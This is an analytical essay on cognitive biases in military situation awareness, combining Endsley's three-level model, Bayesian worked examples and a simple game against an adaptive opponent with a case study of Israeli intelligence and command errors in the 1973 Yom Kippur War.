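# Cognitive biases in military situation awareness: learned patterns, discounted evidence and adaptive opponents

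## What situation awareness is and how a learned pattern distorts it

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Researchers have studied it in combat pilots, air traffic controllers, nuclear plant operators and drivers. In war, much of it concerns an enemy who hides, moves and tries to mislead, so commanders and intelligence analysts never have complete information. They fill the gaps with what they already know about that enemy, such as his manuals, his equipment and how he fought last time.

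That knowledge usually helps. It becomes dangerous when the enemy does something new and the staff explains away reports of it because they do not fit the pattern it has learned. Psychologists call this habit a cognitive bias, an error of judgement that leans in a predictable direction. It can cause very large mistakes about where an enemy is and what he will do. It is also easy to overdiagnose, because many contradictory reports in war are wrong, and an officer who rejects one may have good reason.

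### Perception, comprehension and projection

Mica Endsley, a researcher on human performance, developed a widely used account of situation awareness. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) built a theory of decision making around her 1988 definition, which has three levels. Perception (Level 1) is noticing what is there, such as positions, numbers, movements, terrain and weather. Comprehension (Level 2) is working out what those things mean for one's own purposes. Projection (Level 3) is foreseeing what they will do in the near future.

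Suppose a Blue brigade is defending a river against Red, where Blue and Red are the names military exercises give to the friendly side and the enemy. Red can cross at a bridge in the north or a ford in the south. One night Blue's radar picks up vehicles heading for the bridge, and a patrol confirms that they are trucks. Blue now has perception, meaning it knows what is moving, where and which way, and has some idea how far to trust the radar and the patrol. Comprehension comes next, when Blue's intelligence officer reasons that a Red unit with no plans to move would not need so many trucks, and concludes that they are bringing up ammunition for an attack. Another officer might conclude from the same trucks that Red is restocking a battered unit that intends to stay where it is. The intelligence officer then makes a projection, expecting guns to follow the ammunition, then a barrage, then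 a crossing at the bridge in about two days.

Blue can observe the trucks accurately and still be wrong about the attack. Better radar would not help, because the mistake would be in how the officer interpreted the trucks.

The levels of perception, comprehension and projection operate almost simultaneously and affect each other, as Nofi (2000) argued in *Defining and Measuring Shared Situational Awareness*. In the river example, the officer's projection determines what he perceives next. He expects guns near the northern bridge, so he sends his drones there to look for them and leaves the ford unwatched.

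Nofi chose Endsley's definition from among many. One researcher had counted fifteen, and a colleague of Nofi's who had worked with the US Navy's Top Gun school thought the term "as squishy and ill-defined" as any he knew. Researchers have since come closer to agreeing on the definition than on how to measure it. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) still start from Endsley's three levels in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, but they found no single standard method for measuring situation awareness when the military tests new equipment. Two studies that both report "poor situation awareness" may therefore have measured different things.

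Attention and working memory limit all three levels. Nobody can watch everything, or hold a dozen moving units in mind while calculating where each will be in an hour. Endsley, Holder and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in the Infantry Operational Environment*, adapted the model for the US Army and described how experienced soldiers work around these limits. They match what they see to situations stored in memory. An officer who recognises a set of troop movements as one of the enemy's known manoeuvres understands almost at once what the enemy is doing and is likely to do next, often from only a few cues. The match need not be exact. Memory also supplies default values for missing information. For example, someone who knows which types of vehicle are in a convoy can estimate its speed, and therefore when it will arrive, without having timed it.

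Endsley and colleagues call the resulting expectations a "two-edged sword" because people take in information faster when it agrees with what they expect but make more mistakes when it does not. People tend to distort what they see to fit their expectations. Correcting a wrong mindset is very difficult, even when the conflicting information is plain.

### How a staff estimates the enemy

A headquarters does on paper what one officer does in his head. It produces the enemy estimate, a judgement of where the enemy is, how strong he is, what he intends and what he will do. The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019) describes the procedure in detail. The manual's title changed to *Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment* in January 2024, according to The Lightning Press, a publisher of military handbooks.

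Analysts begin by studying the enemy's doctrine, training and past operations for patterns in how he groups and spaces his forces and times his moves. From these patterns they make a scaled drawing of how he would prefer to attack or defend if terrain and weather did not limit him. A drawing of a defending infantry battalion would show the position of each platoon and the battalion's frontage, depth and obstacles. The Army called this drawing a doctrinal template in its 1994 manual, *FM 34-130*, and now calls it a threat template.

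The analysts then lay the template over a map of the ground and adjust it. If the enemy likes to put his battle positions 1 to 1.5 kilometres apart but a ridge would leave his flank exposed, they move the positions on the drawing. The adjusted drawing, called a situation template, shows one course of action open to the enemy. The staff prepares as many as time allows, ranks them by likelihood and picks out the most dangerous. The commander approves a plan that best counters the most likely course of action and still allows for the others.

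Templates are useful mainly because they are fast to use. Rick Baillergeon and John Sutherland recall carrying dozens of them on transparent "onion skin" sheets, showing how Soviet forces from a platoon to a whole army would attack or defend. In *Tactics 101* (2007), they call these templates a "tremendous time saver".

Learned patterns are also often right, because soldiers under fire fall back on what they have practised. Endsley and colleagues describe American platoons as dependent on drills in close combat, and enemy platoons probably are too. An army that wants thousands of people to act together also cannot change its methods every week. This is why the US Army keeps investing in knowledge of how other armies fight. In *Take Note*, Williams announced a series of manuals on the real tactics of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

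The staff can also use a template to notice what is missing. If Red normally brings up artillery before an attack and nobody has found any, the staff has a gap to investigate that it would not have recognized without the template.

The U.S. Army warns its staffs that these overlays are "largely based on assumption", especially when the enemy is attacking, because a defender stays in place long enough to be found. Analysts also use the enemy's doctrine twice. They start from his known methods and later check the finished template against them, so neither step allows for an enemy who has changed his methods.

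The Army tells staffs to consider how the enemy might create an ambiguous picture to surprise them. Its manual illustrates the point with *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, Ernest Swinton's story of a British platoon guarding a river crossing against the Boers. In the manual's version, a Boer intelligence officer lists what the inexperienced British lieutenant might do. He might leave the crossing until the next day, dig in just beyond it, or fortify the village above it. He might also put his men in the riverbed, against every rule of British doctrine. The Boer officer ranks the riverbed last but keeps it on the list because it would be so dangerous to the Boers, and he asks for scouts to look at both the riverbed and the village.

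### Pattern fixation, confirmation bias and belief persistence

Writers on military error use three terms loosely, and they are worth keeping apart.

Pattern fixation means that an officer keeps judging the enemy by a learned pattern or rule after the evidence has turned against it. The pattern is a general idea about how that enemy behaves, such as that he attacks by road, behind a barrage, at dawn. Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, often saw this fixation among human staffs in wargames run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

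Confirmation bias is seeking, noticing or weighting evidence in favour of what one already believes, whatever the source of the belief, including a hunch or a superior's opinion. An experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper in 1979 demonstrated biased weighting. They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies of its effect on murder rates, one favourable and one unfavourable, and swapped the studies' methods for different readers. People criticised whichever study contradicted their view, regardless of its method, and both groups finished more confident than they had started.

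Belief persistence is the outcome in which someone holds a belief with little change after its support has weakened. It can occur without any mishandling of new reports. Suppose Blue learns that its radar was faulty on the night of the trucks and that the patrol had only repeated what the radar operator told it. The grounds for expecting a northern attack are gone. If the intelligence officer still expects one just as firmly, his belief has persisted even though he had no new evidence to distort.

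In practice, reliance on a learned pattern and selective reading of evidence often occur together. An officer takes his estimate from a template, interprets reports in ways that protect it, and barely changes it. Danger probably makes this more likely, since Endsley and colleagues cite research in which people under stress considered less information and reached decisions before reviewing all they had. But the two problems need different remedies, because better training against unfamiliar enemies might loosen a fixed pattern yet do nothing for an analyst who asks only questions whose answers will please him.

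### What four reports should do to an estimate

Probability theory gives a standard for how far an estimate should move. In the river example, Blue's staff first puts the odds at 4 to 1 that Red will attack in the north, a probability of 80%. Four reports then come in: a patrol finds fresh tracks near the southern ford, a drone films bridging equipment, a radio unit picks up a new headquarters, and a prisoner mentions the south. Each report is twice as likely to appear if Red plans to attack in the south as if he plans to attack in the north. Each is therefore disconfirming evidence, meaning that it is more likely to appear if the favoured hypothesis, here an attack in the north, is false than if it is true.

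The likelihood ratio measures how strong such evidence is. It is the number of times more probable a report is under one hypothesis than under another. For north against south, each of these reports has a ratio of one half. Bayes' rule, the basic rule for combining evidence in probability theory, then needs only multiplication: the new odds are the old odds times the ratio. If the reports are independent, four of them give

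4 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = ¼

or 1 to 4 against the north, a probability of 20%. Blue should now expect the attack in the south about as strongly as it expected it in the north before.

Suppose an analyst treats each report as almost uninformative. He accepts that tracks near the ford are slightly odd, but patrols see tracks everywhere, so he gives the report a ratio of 0.9. He does the same with the other three.

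| Reports received | Probability of a northern attack at ratio 0.5 | Probability of a northern attack at ratio 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| One | 67% | 78% |
| Two | 50% | 76% |
| Three | 33% | 74% |
| Four | 20% | 72% |

He ends up 72% confident in the north, yet he does not look stubborn, because he read every report and moved his estimate in the right direction each time. Each discount is small enough to defend in a staff meeting, but together they reduce the evidence for the south from 16 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. At this rate he would need fourteen such reports before he thought the south more likely than the north, and Red would be across the ford long before that.

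The 20% figure assumes that the four reports are independent. If the patrol, the radio unit and the prisoner were all passing on one rumour, and the drone crew saw bridging equipment because they had heard the rumour and were looking for it, the four reports count as one and the right answer is 67%.

### An opponent who knows the pattern

So far, Red has had a plan and Blue has tried to discover it. A real enemy may be an adaptive opponent, who chooses his plan according to what he thinks Blue expects. A small game shows what happens when a player relies on habit against such an opponent.

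Blue can defend only one of the two crossings, and Red can attack only one. Red gains nothing if he attacks the crossing Blue is defending. If he attacks the undefended crossing, he gains 3 in the north or 2 in the south. Blue loses whatever Red gains.

| | Red attacks north | Red attacks south |
|---|---|---|
| Blue defends north | 0 | 2 |
| Blue defends south | 3 | 0 |

If Blue always defends the same place, Red attacks the other, so Blue has to be unpredictable. Let *p* be the share of the time that Blue guards the north. Attacking the north then gains Red 3(1 − *p*) on average, and attacking the south gains Red 2*p*. Blue does best by making the two equal, which happens when *p* is 0.6. Blue then loses 1.2 on average, whatever Red does.

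Suppose instead that Blue guards the north 80% of the time, out of habit, because its template shows Red attacking there. A northern attack is then worth 0.6 to Red, and a southern one is worth 1.6. If Red notices, it attacks in the south every time, and Blue's average loss rises by a third, from 1.2 to 1.6.

Always guarding the north would be the right habit if Red attacked there four times out of five whatever Blue did. Blue would lose only 0.4 on average, compared with 1.2 for the 60% mix. Officers come to trust a template because it works so well against an enemy who keeps to his manual. But if Red notices that Blue always guards the north, Blue loses 2, the worst result so far.

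Blue may get no early warning from its own losses. If Red plays its best mix, 40% north and 60% south, Blue loses 1.2 on average at any value of *p*, including 80%. The bad habit doesn't increase Blue's average loss until Red starts to exploit it.

Blue's 4 to 1 odds came from Red's past behaviour, and once Red has adapted, that record no longer describes him. Only new evidence can correct the odds, and an analyst who shrinks every ratio to 0.9 discards most of that evidence. Red can also plant misleading evidence, for example by driving empty trucks to the northern bridge because he knows Blue is looking for trucks there. Kott and colleagues point out that deceivers have routinely exploited the human tendency to look for confirming evidence.

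The game leaves out a good deal, including how Red learns Blue's habits. Real armies do not fight the same battle a hundred times, so Red cannot simply count Blue's choices, but he can read Blue's manuals and watch its exercises and earlier wars. The U.S. Army assumes that its enemies have done this for three decades and that several have changed their forces and methods as a result.

### When discounting a report is reasonable

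Marvin Cohen, a decision researcher who worked on intelligence analysis for the US Army in the 1980s, argues in *Decision Making "Biases" and Support for Assumption-Based Higher-Order Reasoning* (2013) that explaining away a conflicting report can be rational. The analyst at 72%, whom the discussion above treats as mistaken, may therefore have been reasoning soundly.

His example is close to the one at the river. An analyst believes that the enemy is planning to attack. Radar shows trucks moving towards the front, which fits. He then expects to see artillery moving up, but sees none. This counts against an attack only if a chain of other assumptions holds. The enemy may be skipping the barrage to achieve surprise, or its guns may have broken down or be hidden by trees or camouflage. The trucks may also have been civilian, in which case the analyst should have doubted the first observation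 and not the second. To be consistent, he must give up at least one of his beliefs, but it need not be the belief that an attack is planned.

In Cohen's numerical example, the analyst starts out 90% confident of an attack. He thinks there is a 20% chance of seeing no artillery if an attack is coming, and an 80% chance if it is not. When he sees none, Bayes' rule lowers his confidence to 69%. But he may then realise that he had simply assumed the guns would be visible, and change the two figures to 40% and 60%. He may also think again about the trucks, decide that they are certainly military, and raise his starting figure to 99%. Bayes' rule now gives 99% (98.5% before rounding). He is more confident of an attack than he was before he failed to find the artillery, and his probabilities are still consistent. For Cohen, Bayes' rule tests whether a set of beliefs is consistent at one moment,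 but does not determine which of them to change.

He is right about that, but the example also shows where such reasoning can go wrong. In the revised figures, the missing artillery still counts against an attack, by 3 to 2. If the analyst had changed only his view of the artillery and kept his starting figure, he would have finished at 86%. All of the increase comes from the second change, which raised the starting odds from 9 to 1 up to 99 to 1, and he made it after seeing a result he did not like. He may have had a good reason to think harder about the trucks then, but an outsider would want to hear it.

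The argument is stronger still when the enemy may be planting reports. In the earlier example, the two-to-one ratio could mean that each of the four reports from the south has a 60% chance of appearing if Red is going to attack there and a 30% chance if he is not. If there is also a one in ten chance that a Red bound for the north is running a deception good enough to produce all four, the reports together are nearly as likely under a northern attack (11%) as under a southern one (13%). The probability of a northern attack is then 77%, so the analyst at 72%, who looked biased, gave the reports slightly too much weight.

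So the final number cannot show whether an analyst was biased. One has to look at how he got there.

The most useful check is whether he would have given the same reason for doubting a report that agreed with him. Endsley and colleagues describe soldiers at Fort Hood, among the first to train with digital maps of the battlefield, who learned to discount any enemy position more than a few minutes old. That is sound practice, because an old position may be out of date whether or not it fits what the soldiers expect. The people who read about capital punishment failed this check. Analysts can guard against the same failure by deciding how much weight a type of report deserves before any arrive. Cohen concedes that people who had done this might well have contradicted those decisions when they later reacted to the evidence.

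A sound reason for discounting evidence also implies something the analyst can check. If he stays at 77% because the enemy may be deceiving him, he must now believe there is about a 70% chance that a deception is under way. A deception should leave signs, perhaps dummy vehicles at the ford or radio traffic with no troops behind it. He should send a patrol to look, and drop the idea if it finds real bridges and real ammunition. Cohen accepts that analysts cannot work without assumptions, but asks them to be ready to withdraw those assumptions when they lead to trouble.

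The number of assumptions also matters. One deception plan would account for all four reports. An analyst who rejects that explanation must assume that the patrol was mistaken, the drone crew misread the film, the radio unit heard a routine exercise and the prisoner lied. If each assumption has a one in three chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is one in 81. Cohen expects that as the excuses accumulate, the analyst will at some point see that giving up the favoured hypothesis makes everything simpler. The change may then be sudden. Cohen takes his examples of such shifts from the history of science and does not address the problem that in a battle the change may come too late.

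He is least forgiving about how analysts collect information. He can defend treating an awkward report as harmless, but searching for more evidence seems irrational to him if the analyst already knows that any result will support the same conclusion. For example, a commander wastes his last drone by sending it to the northern bridge if he would take trucks there as proof of an attack and an empty road as proof of good camouflage.

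Cohen's remedy was to make analysts argue against their own conclusions. An interviewer asks the analyst to imagine that an infallible crystal ball shows his conclusion is false although all his evidence is true, and to explain how that could be. The interviewer then says the crystal ball has ruled out that explanation and asks for another, and so on. Army intelligence officers kept producing new possibilities this way after direct questioning had stopped yielding any. One officer who had given his conclusion a probability of 1.0 then came up with eight ways it could be wrong, and gave them an average probability of 0.31.

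## The Israeli estimates of October 1973

At 2.05 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together. Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai, which Israel had taken from Egypt in the Six Day War of 1967, and Syrian tanks drove into the Golan Heights. Israel kept only a small regular army on the two fronts and relied on reservists, who needed about two days to mobilise. Major General Eli Zeira, Israel's director of military intelligence, had promised 48 hours' warning of any attack. He gave nine and a half hours' warning, and the start time he predicted was wrong by four hours.

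Two days later Israeli generals made another large error, this time about an enemy they were already fighting. They sent tanks almost unaccompanied against Egyptian infantry who had trained for months to destroy tanks.

### The Concept

After the war, the Israeli government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the supreme court. In its interim report, the Agranat Commission (1974) put much of the blame for the surprise on "the conception", now usually translated as the Concept. The idea was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, above all at the main airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

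The Concept was a pattern learned from experience, though it concerned when an enemy would fight, not how. In 1967 Israeli pilots destroyed 304 Egyptian aircraft on the ground, and Israeli tanks reached the canal in four days. In January 1970 Israel bombed the Egyptian heartland and Egypt could not stop it. Egypt's generals had drawn much the same lesson, according to the military historian George Gawrych in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*. In January 1972 the war minister, Muhammad Sadiq, told President Anwar Sadat that a limited war would gain nothing and that the air force was not ready for a big one. Most senior commanders agreed. At that point the Concept was a fair description of the Egyptian high command's thinking.

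Sadat did not share their view. He wanted to break a diplomatic deadlock and needed only a foothold across the canal. He had told his commanders in 1971 that even "ten centimeters" of Sinai would help him. He dismissed Sadiq in October 1972, and the new war minister planned a crossing that would stay within range of Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles. Egypt then no longer needed an air force to match Israel's, which was the condition Israeli analysts were watching for. An analyst who kept checking for it would have found little cause for alarm.

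The second part of the Concept did further damage. According to *Command Dysfunction* (Dahl, 1996), the reasoning was that Syria would not attack without Egypt, and Egypt would not attack because it lacked the aircraft. Because the estimate depended on this one judgement about the Egyptian air force, Syria could mass any number of tanks on the Golan without changing the estimate.

### Ten days of warnings

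On 13 September Israeli pilots shot down twelve Syrian fighters and lost one aircraft. Israeli leaders expected Syria to retaliate, and that expectation affected how they interpreted the Syrian preparations that followed. Gawrych describes most of the warning signs. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* adds a warning from a spy, and the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* adds two from a junior officer.

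| Date in 1973 | What the Israelis learned | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September | Syria has cancelled leave, called up reservists and mobilised civilian vehicles | A show of force, or at worst a grab at part of the Golan |
| From 27 September | Egypt calls up reservists and moves troops to the canal, with unusually heavy radio traffic | The annual autumn exercise, which Egypt had announced well in advance |
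| 30 September | Almost the whole Syrian army is in positions from which it could attack | Syria would not fight alone |
| 1 October | Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian source of Israel's Mossad, warns of war | Zeira was unsure how far to trust him |
| 1 and 3 October | Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov of Southern Command hands his superior papers on Egypt's war preparations | The estimate did not change |
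| Night of 4 October | Soviet aircraft are coming to evacuate the families of Soviet officials from Egypt and Syria | Nobody could explain it |

An exercise would explain most of the Egyptian evidence, including the reservists, the troop movements and at least some of the radio traffic. An analyst who assumed that an exercise was under way did not need a separate innocent explanation for each of these signs, although the commission noted that the forces along the front lines were of unprecedented size.

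The Soviet evacuation did not fit the estimate that war was unlikely. When Lieutenant General David Elazar, the chief of staff, met his senior commanders at 8.25 a.m. on 5 October, none of them could explain it. Gawrych writes that the news shook even Zeira, but that he soon found comfort in the Concept again. The intelligence branch continued to rate the chance of war as "low probability" and even "lower than low".

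Elazar cancelled leave, put the armed forces on their highest alert and sent the rest of an armoured brigade to the Golan, where Gawrych believes it prevented a Syrian capture of the heights. He did not call up the reserves, because he still expected at least a day or two of warning. At about 4.30 the next morning Zeira reported that the attack would come that day at 6 p.m. The Egyptians had wanted to attack at that hour and the Syrians at dawn, and the two had settled on 2.05 p.m. only on 3 October.

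### False alarms, deception and the cost of mobilising

In his defence, Zeira pointed out that Egypt had massed troops in 1971, in 1972 and in May 1973 without attacking. He testified that an officer who sees such a build-up for the fourth time takes it as evidence of a drill. In May the government had called up some reservists at great expense despite his branch's assurances, which proved correct. As a result, senior commanders questioned the branch's estimates less closely in October.

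"Low probability" was a reasonable estimate of the chance of war from the troop movements alone. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of estimating a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary case of each kind to the real ones. After three massings without a war, it gives a one in five chance that the fourth means war. Dahl counts twenty Egyptian mobilisations between January and September 1973, which lowers the chance for the next one to one in 22, or about 5%.

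Zeira's estimate that the probability of war was "lower than low" was not reasonable after the Soviet families left. If he had started from odds of 21 to 1 against war and judged an evacuation only five times as likely before a war as before an exercise, his estimate should have risen to 19%. At twenty times as likely, it should have reached 49%. These ratios are invented, but it is hard to think of a sensible one that would have kept his estimate so low.

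Egypt had also created much of the record itself. It rehearsed repeatedly along the canal, which Dahl treats as a deliberate attempt to make the Israelis regard heavy activity there as normal. In the final days, units marched up to the canal to train, then marched away and left some of their men hidden behind a sand rampart. On 4 October the government announced that it was demobilising 20,000 troops. Newspapers reported on sailing races for naval officers. Egyptian divisional commanders learned the date of the attack only on 3 October, and platoon commanders learned it six hours beforehand.

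Deception on that scale could seriously mislead even an unbiased staff. But the plan worked by encouraging what the Israelis already believed, and Gawrych warns that Egyptian accounts make it sound neater than it was. Egypt and Syria nearly exposed the plan by telling the Soviet Union what was coming, which led to the evacuation. Deception explains why the Israelis believed the exercise was real, but not why they kept their estimate after learning of the evacuation, which an exercise could not explain.

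Even with a correct estimate of the probability of war, Elazar would still have had to decide whether to mobilise. If *C* is the harm from a wasted call-up and *L* is the harm from an attack without the reserves in place, mobilising is the better choice whenever the probability of war is higher than *C*/*L*. At 19%, Israel should have mobilised if a surprise attack would do at least a little over five times as much harm as a false alarm. The commission, which did not make this calculation, came to a similar view. It held that Elazar should have recommended partial mobilisation at the start of the week and extensive mobilisation by the morning of 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

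Israeli leaders did not think *L* was very large. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, told the commission that the defence establishment had been "fairly certain" the army could hold off a first strike, according to Israel National News' *Gen. David Elazar, Chief of Staff in 1973*. With that belief, a cautious leader could decide to wait, since it was a holy day, a call-up was expensive and war was judged unlikely. The belief was badly wrong, and it had little to do with predicting Sadat's intentions.

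### The silent listening devices

Israel had secret listening equipment in Egypt, called the "special means of collection", that could pick up telephone and cable traffic as well as conversations in the rooms with the telephones. One device fell into Egyptian hands a few months before the war, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), and officials restricted use of the others for fear of losing them. From June 1973 the Israelis switched them on only for a few hours every few weeks, to check that they worked, according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. Only Zeira could order further use. Menachem Digli, the head of the collection department, repeatedly asked him to do so, but he refused, according to declassified testimony reported in Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*.

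Dayan and Prime Minister Golda Meir were certain that these devices would alert them. In *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013), the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph argues that this misunderstanding is the missing explanation for why Israel failed to mobilise despite its wealth of information. Silence from a device is strong evidence against war only if the device is working. If it is switched off, its silence has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change the estimated probability of war. Dayan and Meir may have reasoned correctly from a false premise, which is not a cognitive bias.

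Zeira is harder to defend because, although he had a real reason to protect the devices, their whole purpose was to give warning in a week like that one, and he was passing up evidence that might have contradicted him. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, has reopened the questions of whether Zeira deliberately misled his superiors and how likely the devices were to have given a warning. If they would have picked up nothing, Israel lost no information through his refusal, though it still left his superiors with a false sense of safety.

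### One man or a whole system

The commission described Zeira as an officer of outstanding ability who was too ready to act as the final judge of intelligence matters. It recommended removing him, his head of research Arye Shalev, and Elazar. It cleared Dayan of direct personal responsibility and praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation on the Saturday morning. Many Israelis concluded that it had made the generals scapegoats for the politicians.

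The Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli research centre, objects in *Sudden attack* (2022), its review of Bar-Joseph's book on surprise attacks, that blaming one or two people oversimplifies. That seems right about 1973. Zeira had been chief for only a year and had inherited the Concept. Shalev had run research since 1967 and told the commission that he held the Concept flexibly, but the commission found that his evaluations never departed from it. The intelligence branch was also the only body in the country that produced such estimates, so ministers had no second opinion. A forceful chief can still discourage dissent, and the branch did punish some. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that one intelligence officer received a reprimand for warning that Syria would attack.

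According to the CIA (2012), American analysts, who did not work for Zeira, made a similar mistake in assuming that the Arabs would avoid war after the defeat of 1967. Their mistake is weaker support than it looks, because they also relied on Israel's judgement of its own security.

Pattern fixation therefore explains the return to the Concept on 5 October very well. It explains less about the week before, when past false alarms made an exercise a better guess than an attack, and even less about the decision not to mobilize the reserves.

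### Missiles against tanks and aircraft

Gershon Hacohen, a retired Israeli general, thinks the intelligence failure has had too much attention. In *The Yom Kippur War*, Hacohen (2020) argues that the army's senior command stressed the failure from the start because doing so covered up their own poor preparation.

Israel had prepared to fight the 1967 war again. In that war, its tanks had raced across Sinai with little or no infantry while its aircraft controlled the air. Israel then spent its money on more tanks and aircraft, neglected infantry and artillery, and expected pilots to serve as "flying artillery".

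Egypt built its plan around that army. Egyptian anti-aircraft missiles and guns covered about twenty kilometres of Sinai beyond the canal, and Egyptian troops were to stop after twelve to fifteen. There, infantry armed with Sagger guided missiles, which could hit a tank a mile away, and RPG-7 rocket launchers for closer range would wait for Israeli tanks. Tanks need infantry, mortars or artillery to suppress such troops. The Israelis had few of these and relied on aircraft instead, but the anti-aircraft missiles kept the aircraft away or made them bomb from too far off. The anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles would each have done less damage without the other.

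The Israelis could have foreseen part of this. They had built a sand wall up to 25 metres high along their side of the canal and estimated that Egypt would need at least 24 hours to get through it and establish a sizable bridgehead. Egyptian engineers found that high-pressure water pumps could cut a gap in two hours. They used the pumps in training exercises, but the Israelis apparently missed the significance of this.

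When the attack began on 6 October, the 291 Israeli tanks in Sinai were still in the rear because Major General Shmuel Gonen, the southern front commander, had ordered them forward for four o'clock. They then rushed to relieve the forts along the canal and ran into the missile teams. Meanwhile, Gonen's headquarters spent hours looking for the main thrust its officers had been trained to expect, but there was none because Egypt had sent five divisions across on a broad front. By the next morning, about 100 of the tanks were left.

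### The counterattack of 8 October

Elazar understood the new danger by the evening of 7 October, when he flew to Sinai to plan a counterattack. Major General Avraham Adan's division would attack from north to south along the Egyptian bridgehead, staying at least three kilometres from the canal to avoid the missiles. Major General Ariel Sharon's division would wait in reserve. Nobody was to approach the forts, or to cross the canal without Elazar's permission. Even this cautious plan relied on an Israeli intelligence estimate of 400 Egyptian tanks on the east bank, when the true figure was closer to 800.

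Shortly after midnight Gonen changed the plan. He now wanted Adan to drive towards the forts and prepare to cross. Dahl finds that Elazar's staff received the change in writing but missed or misunderstood it. Gonen could not reach Adan directly, so he sent the new order through a radio relay. Adan took it for a question about whether such a move was feasible. Sharon thought rescuing the forts had become the main task.

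Adan's attack started at 8.06 a.m. with only about 50 tanks, because fighting further north had tied down one brigade and another had not yet arrived. The leading brigade strayed too far east and drove past the Egyptian positions. Gonen took the lack of resistance as a sign of victory, but it was equally consistent with the brigade having missed the enemy. He could have found out which was true by checking the brigade's position.

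His staff were also listening to Adan's radio traffic and took its broken, confused messages as signs of success. At 9.55 Gonen asked for permission to cross the canal and passed on only the good news. Ten minutes later his headquarters reported that the Egyptian army was about to collapse. Elazar was in a cabinet meeting that was interrupted at least five times in an hour while he dealt with Gonen through an assistant. He doubted that such success could come so easily, according to Dahl, but he approved the crossing and released Sharon to drive south.

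At eleven o'clock a single battalion of about 25 tanks attacked towards the canal. It got within 800 metres before Egyptian fire destroyed 18 of them in minutes. Adan had lost radio contact with the brigade and did not know this had happened. At 1.30 p.m. he tried again with a larger force, but heavy fire stopped one battalion and another charged on alone. That battalion also lost 18 of its 25 tanks, and the Egyptians captured its commander. Sharon was by now on his way south, and the Egyptians took some of the high ground he had left. Gonen called him back at 2.45, too late for him to help much. Adan's division had begun the day with 183 tanks and ended it with about 100. Dahl puts total Israeli losses at about 150.

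At six that evening Elazar, who did not yet know how badly the day had gone, boasted to reporters that his army would soon break the Arabs' bones. Gonen had learned more by the end of the day and said, "It's not the Egyptian Army of 1967."

Bad communications, made worse by Egyptian jamming, explain a lot of this. Gonen also had other reasons to hurry, including the men trapped in the forts and perhaps the fear of an early ceasefire. But confusion alone should produce pessimistic errors as well as optimistic ones. When information was missing, Gonen's headquarters repeatedly assumed good news, as one would expect from officers who were sure the Egyptians would break. These officers had less excuse than Zeira, because they had seen the Egyptians destroy most of a division over the previous day and a half.

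Adan later said that he and his colleagues had been "prisoners of our own doctrine", which was to attack fast and carry the war into enemy territory. Because of that doctrine, the army had decided years earlier to give him few guns and infantrymen. A clear-headed commander could not have found more that morning, but he could have waited for them, as Adan had urged the night before.

### How quickly the Israelis adapted

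Elazar changed his mind about the Egyptian infantry within about thirty hours of the start of the war, but his subordinates took longer. He suspended attacks in Sinai on the night of 8 October, but Sharon attacked the next day and lost some fifty tanks. On 10 October Elazar put Haim Bar-Lev, a former chief of staff, in command over Gonen. On 11 October the army began training instructors on American TOW anti-tank missiles.

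The Egyptians then changed their own method. Syria was losing and begged for help, so Sadat overruled his generals and ordered an advance towards the Sinai passes, which were more than fifty kilometres from the canal and far outside the missile cover. On 14 October his tanks attacked over open ground against Israelis waiting in defensive positions. Egypt lost about 250 tanks, more than in all the previous days of the war combined, and Israeli troops crossed the canal the following night.

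Elazar told Meir, "We are back to ourselves and they are back to themselves." He was seeing the 1967 pattern again, but Gawrych notes that the Egyptians still had surprises for him. In the first week, the Israelis had not found a way to beat infantry and anti-aircraft missiles used together. They had learned to stop attacking them, and were fortunate that Sadat gave up the combination. More fundamental changes, such as adding self-propelled artillery and better infantry carriers, came after the war.

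### Signals, noise and hindsight

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor is the classic study of surprise attack. She called the clues that point to an attack "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them "noise". Before the attack, nobody can be sure which is which. According to INSS (2025), Wohlstetter thought the Americans had lacked concrete warnings, whereas Israel in 1973 had reliable ones and misread them. The contrast is real but slightly overstated, since the outbreak of war five days later makes Marwan's warning of 1 October look reliable now.

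Richard Betts, an American political scientist, went further in a 1978 article and argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous, leaders have their own convictions, and every remedy has drawbacks. If analysts sound the alarm more readily, they will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and people will stop listening. Israel had just experienced this when it acted on a warning in May 1973, at some expense, and gave the next one less weight. On this view, reforms such as the devil's advocate office that Israeli intelligence created after the war can reduce the number of failures but cannot end them. Scholars in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security studies, also doubted that reorganising agencies would end such failures.

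Betts therefore wanted governments to prepare to survive a failure of warning. The commission found that Israel's army had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular forces alone, because it had treated Zeira's promise of warning as certain. This is perhaps the commission's most useful finding, since the army could have prepared such a plan without knowing anything about what Sadat intended.

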